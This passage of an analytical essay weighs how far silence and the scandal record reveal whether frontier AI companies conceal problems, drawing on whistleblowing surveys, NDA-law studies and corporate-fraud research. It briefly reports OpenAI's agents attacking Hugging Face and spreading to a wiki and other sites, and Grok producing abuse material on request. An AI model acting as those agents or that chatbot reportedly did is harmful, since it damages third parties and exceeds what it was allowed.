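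Surveys give a rough idea of how often people report misconduct. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) found that half of employees who witness misconduct don't report it. Jaeger cites a 2023 survey in which 72 per cent of those who had observed misconduct said they had reported it. That figure includes people who told only their employer. Speaking publicly is a much bigger step, so a probability of 0.5 that a witness does so is probably too high, even for someone with no contract restricting what they can say. If the probability is 0.1, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of ten witnesses will speak publicly.

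The effect of contracts is easier to study because in 2019 and 2020 California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted non-disclosure agreements about misconduct at work. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared companies based in those states with companies elsewhere. After the laws changed, the press published more negative non-financial news about companies in the three states and cited employees as sources more often. The increase came from large companies and those that already got a lot of press attention. Financial news didn't change, as one would expect if the laws caused the increase, because they didn't cover trade secrets.

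Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026) uses workers' reviews on the website Glassdoor to study the same three states. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), average employer ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent, and reviewers became less likely to hide who they were.

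These changes show that contracts suppress bad news, but they are far smaller than the tenfold drop in the example. OpenAI's old exit agreements may have had a stronger effect than an ordinary contract because they put vested equity at risk. The laws in the three states also protected people who disclosed misconduct, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. It would be reasonable to give little weight to the silence of people who left OpenAI before it dropped those terms in May 2024, and somewhat more to silence since then.

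The silence example also assumes that the ten decide separately, but one event can frighten all of them at once. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The tool reportedly compared news articles containing leaked information with internal messages and documents to work out who had had access to it. If news like this has a 0.3 probability of silencing everyone, and each person otherwise decides separately and speaks with a probability of 0.5, the chance of total silence rises from 0.001 to about 0.30.

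The number of people who could have known also matters. If only two of the ten saw the problem, the chance that both keep quiet is one in four even without a contract. Silence is therefore more informative about things that many people saw, such as a cancelled round of tests, than about a conversation between two executives.

### What research on corporate fraud adds

Base rates, meaning how often something happens in similar cases, can help in setting the prior and in deciding how much weight to give silence. AI companies are too few and too new to provide good base rates, so the nearest substitute is research on corporate fraud.

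*Who Blows the Whistle* includes 152 frauds that were revealed by someone other than the company's management or board. Employees revealed 17 per cent of these, and the media and industry regulators revealed 13 per cent each. Auditors revealed about 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial markets regulator, revealed 7 per cent. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent.

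In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee who spoke out was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having significantly different duties afterwards. Even this may understate how badly employees who speak out would usually be treated, because those who expected worse probably kept quiet. Financial rewards made employees more likely to speak out. In healthcare, where an employee who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare didn't have more frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have prompted false accusations.

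Auditors who exposed a fraud often suffered for it too. Half lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of those whose client's fraud was exposed by somebody else. AI evaluators such as METR face a similar risk. But auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a new standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. AI evaluators might find more if governments gave them a comparable duty, though it's hard to separate the effect of the standard from that of the scandals.

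All of these cases are frauds that somebody discovered. To estimate how many nobody discovers, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies had to find a new auditor, and journalists, investors and the new auditors examined them unusually closely. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the collapse, and assumed that these had been as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, then:

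**Share of frauds normally detected = rate of revealed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of revealed fraud at former Andersen clients**

The researchers estimate that about one-third of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. Dyck said in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that three times as much fraud had come to light at the former Andersen clients. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the scrutiny of those companies probably missed some frauds. Using the one-third rate, the researchers estimate that in an average year about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud, which broadly means misleading investors. They call these frauds "alleged" because companies settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

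That 10 per cent is a poor prior for the probability that an AI company is hiding test results. Financial fraud breaks detailed, long-established rules, while a company can often leave a bad result out of a system card without breaking any law. The accounting figures also come from thousands of listed companies, and there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, each with its own habits.

AI staff may also find it harder to recognise wrongdoing than, say, an accountant who sees an invented sale, because it may not be clear whether a model's odd behaviour matters. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey in which roughly half of frontier-company insiders doubted that they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. Most didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. California's SB 53 may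 have improved matters since, but it offers whistleblowers no reward like the one in healthcare.

Research on fraud looks more encouraging, but it may not apply well to AI companies. In the 2026 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43 per cent of frauds came to light after a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Professional Security (2026). These are mostly cases of people stealing from their employers, who want to hear about it. A safety researcher who thinks the company itself is misleading the public has to report it to that same company or go outside.

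The general pattern probably carries over to frontier AI companies. Insiders and journalists find a good deal that official watchdogs miss, people who speak up tend to suffer for it, and much stays hidden until something forces outsiders to look closely. A clean public record is therefore only weak evidence that a company has nothing to disclose.

### Why OpenAI fills the record

Most of the detailed evidence about candour at AI companies concerns OpenAI, because its board split in public, a co-founder who had become a rival sued it, and its agents attacked a company that kept good logs. No court has forced Google or Meta to produce anything like Sutskever's memo, so we don't know whether their internal documents would be just as embarrassing or contain nothing of interest.

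Uneven scrutiny can make comparisons between companies misleading. In an invented example, two companies each conceal six serious facts. Each fact has a 50 per cent chance of coming out at the first company, which is under heavy scrutiny, and a 10 per cent chance at the second. On average, the public learns three of the first company's secrets, but there is a 53 per cent chance that it learns none of the second's. In that case, many readers would wrongly conclude that the second company was the honest one.

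After July 2026, OpenAI was in much the same position as Andersen's former clients. Once outsiders started looking for traces of its agents, they found the wiki and more than ten other websites. But we can't use the Andersen method to estimate how much OpenAI's rivals are hiding, because it works only if the companies that came under scrutiny were like the others beforehand, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents and safeguards were typical.

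There is a little evidence about the other companies. AIWI lists 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI. In one, more than 30 current and former workers said that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. Another concerns an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. AIWI selected the 16 cases from more than 70 and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them, so the counts don't reliably show which company behaves worst. They do show that xAI's absence from the court records on safety isn't a sign of candour.

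Chinese developers are even harder to assess. AIWI's staff survey, for example, is open to people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Legal discovery in the US and English-language reporting also reach Chinese companies less easily. A reader with no evidence about DeepSeek's internal conduct should keep their initial prior and not count the lack of scandals in the company's favour.

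Comparisons between companies should use evidence collected the same way for each, such as the Transparency Index or the dates of system cards. Memos and testimony from OpenAI can support detailed claims about OpenAI, but they can't show that it is less candid than a company that hasn't been sued.

### Hindsight, executives and old conduct

Hindsight makes early signs look clearer than they were. After the attack on Hugging Face, it seems obvious that OpenAI's on-call staff should have stopped the test in June. To judge them fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled that spring and how many were false alarms. Their mistake is harder to excuse if this was the only alert of its kind than if it was one of two hundred.

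Hindsight can also make a company look better than it should, for example when it skips a safety review and gets lucky. In either case, readers can judge the decision better by asking what a competent colleague would have concluded that day from what people wrote at the time.

Another common error is to treat evidence about one executive as evidence about the whole company. Suppose an account has a ratio of 4 for the claim that Altman misled his directors about a safety review. Its ratio for the claim that OpenAI's system cards leave out bad results might be only 1.2, because many other people write and check those cards. The ratio is probably still a little above 1 because a chief executive influences what staff think they can get away with. Similarly, Dario Amodei's public warnings about AI are weak evidence that Anthropic's risk reports are complete.

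Evidence also goes out of date. Much of the testimony about OpenAI's leadership concerns 2022 and 2023. Since then, most of the directors have changed, the company has dropped its exit terms, and new laws have made some disclosures compulsory. Altman still runs the company, so the old accounts still have some value, but a claim about OpenAI in December 2026 needs evidence from 2026. Anyone who judged Google by the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would have been wrong about Gemini 4 Argon, which came out with a full report eighteen months later.
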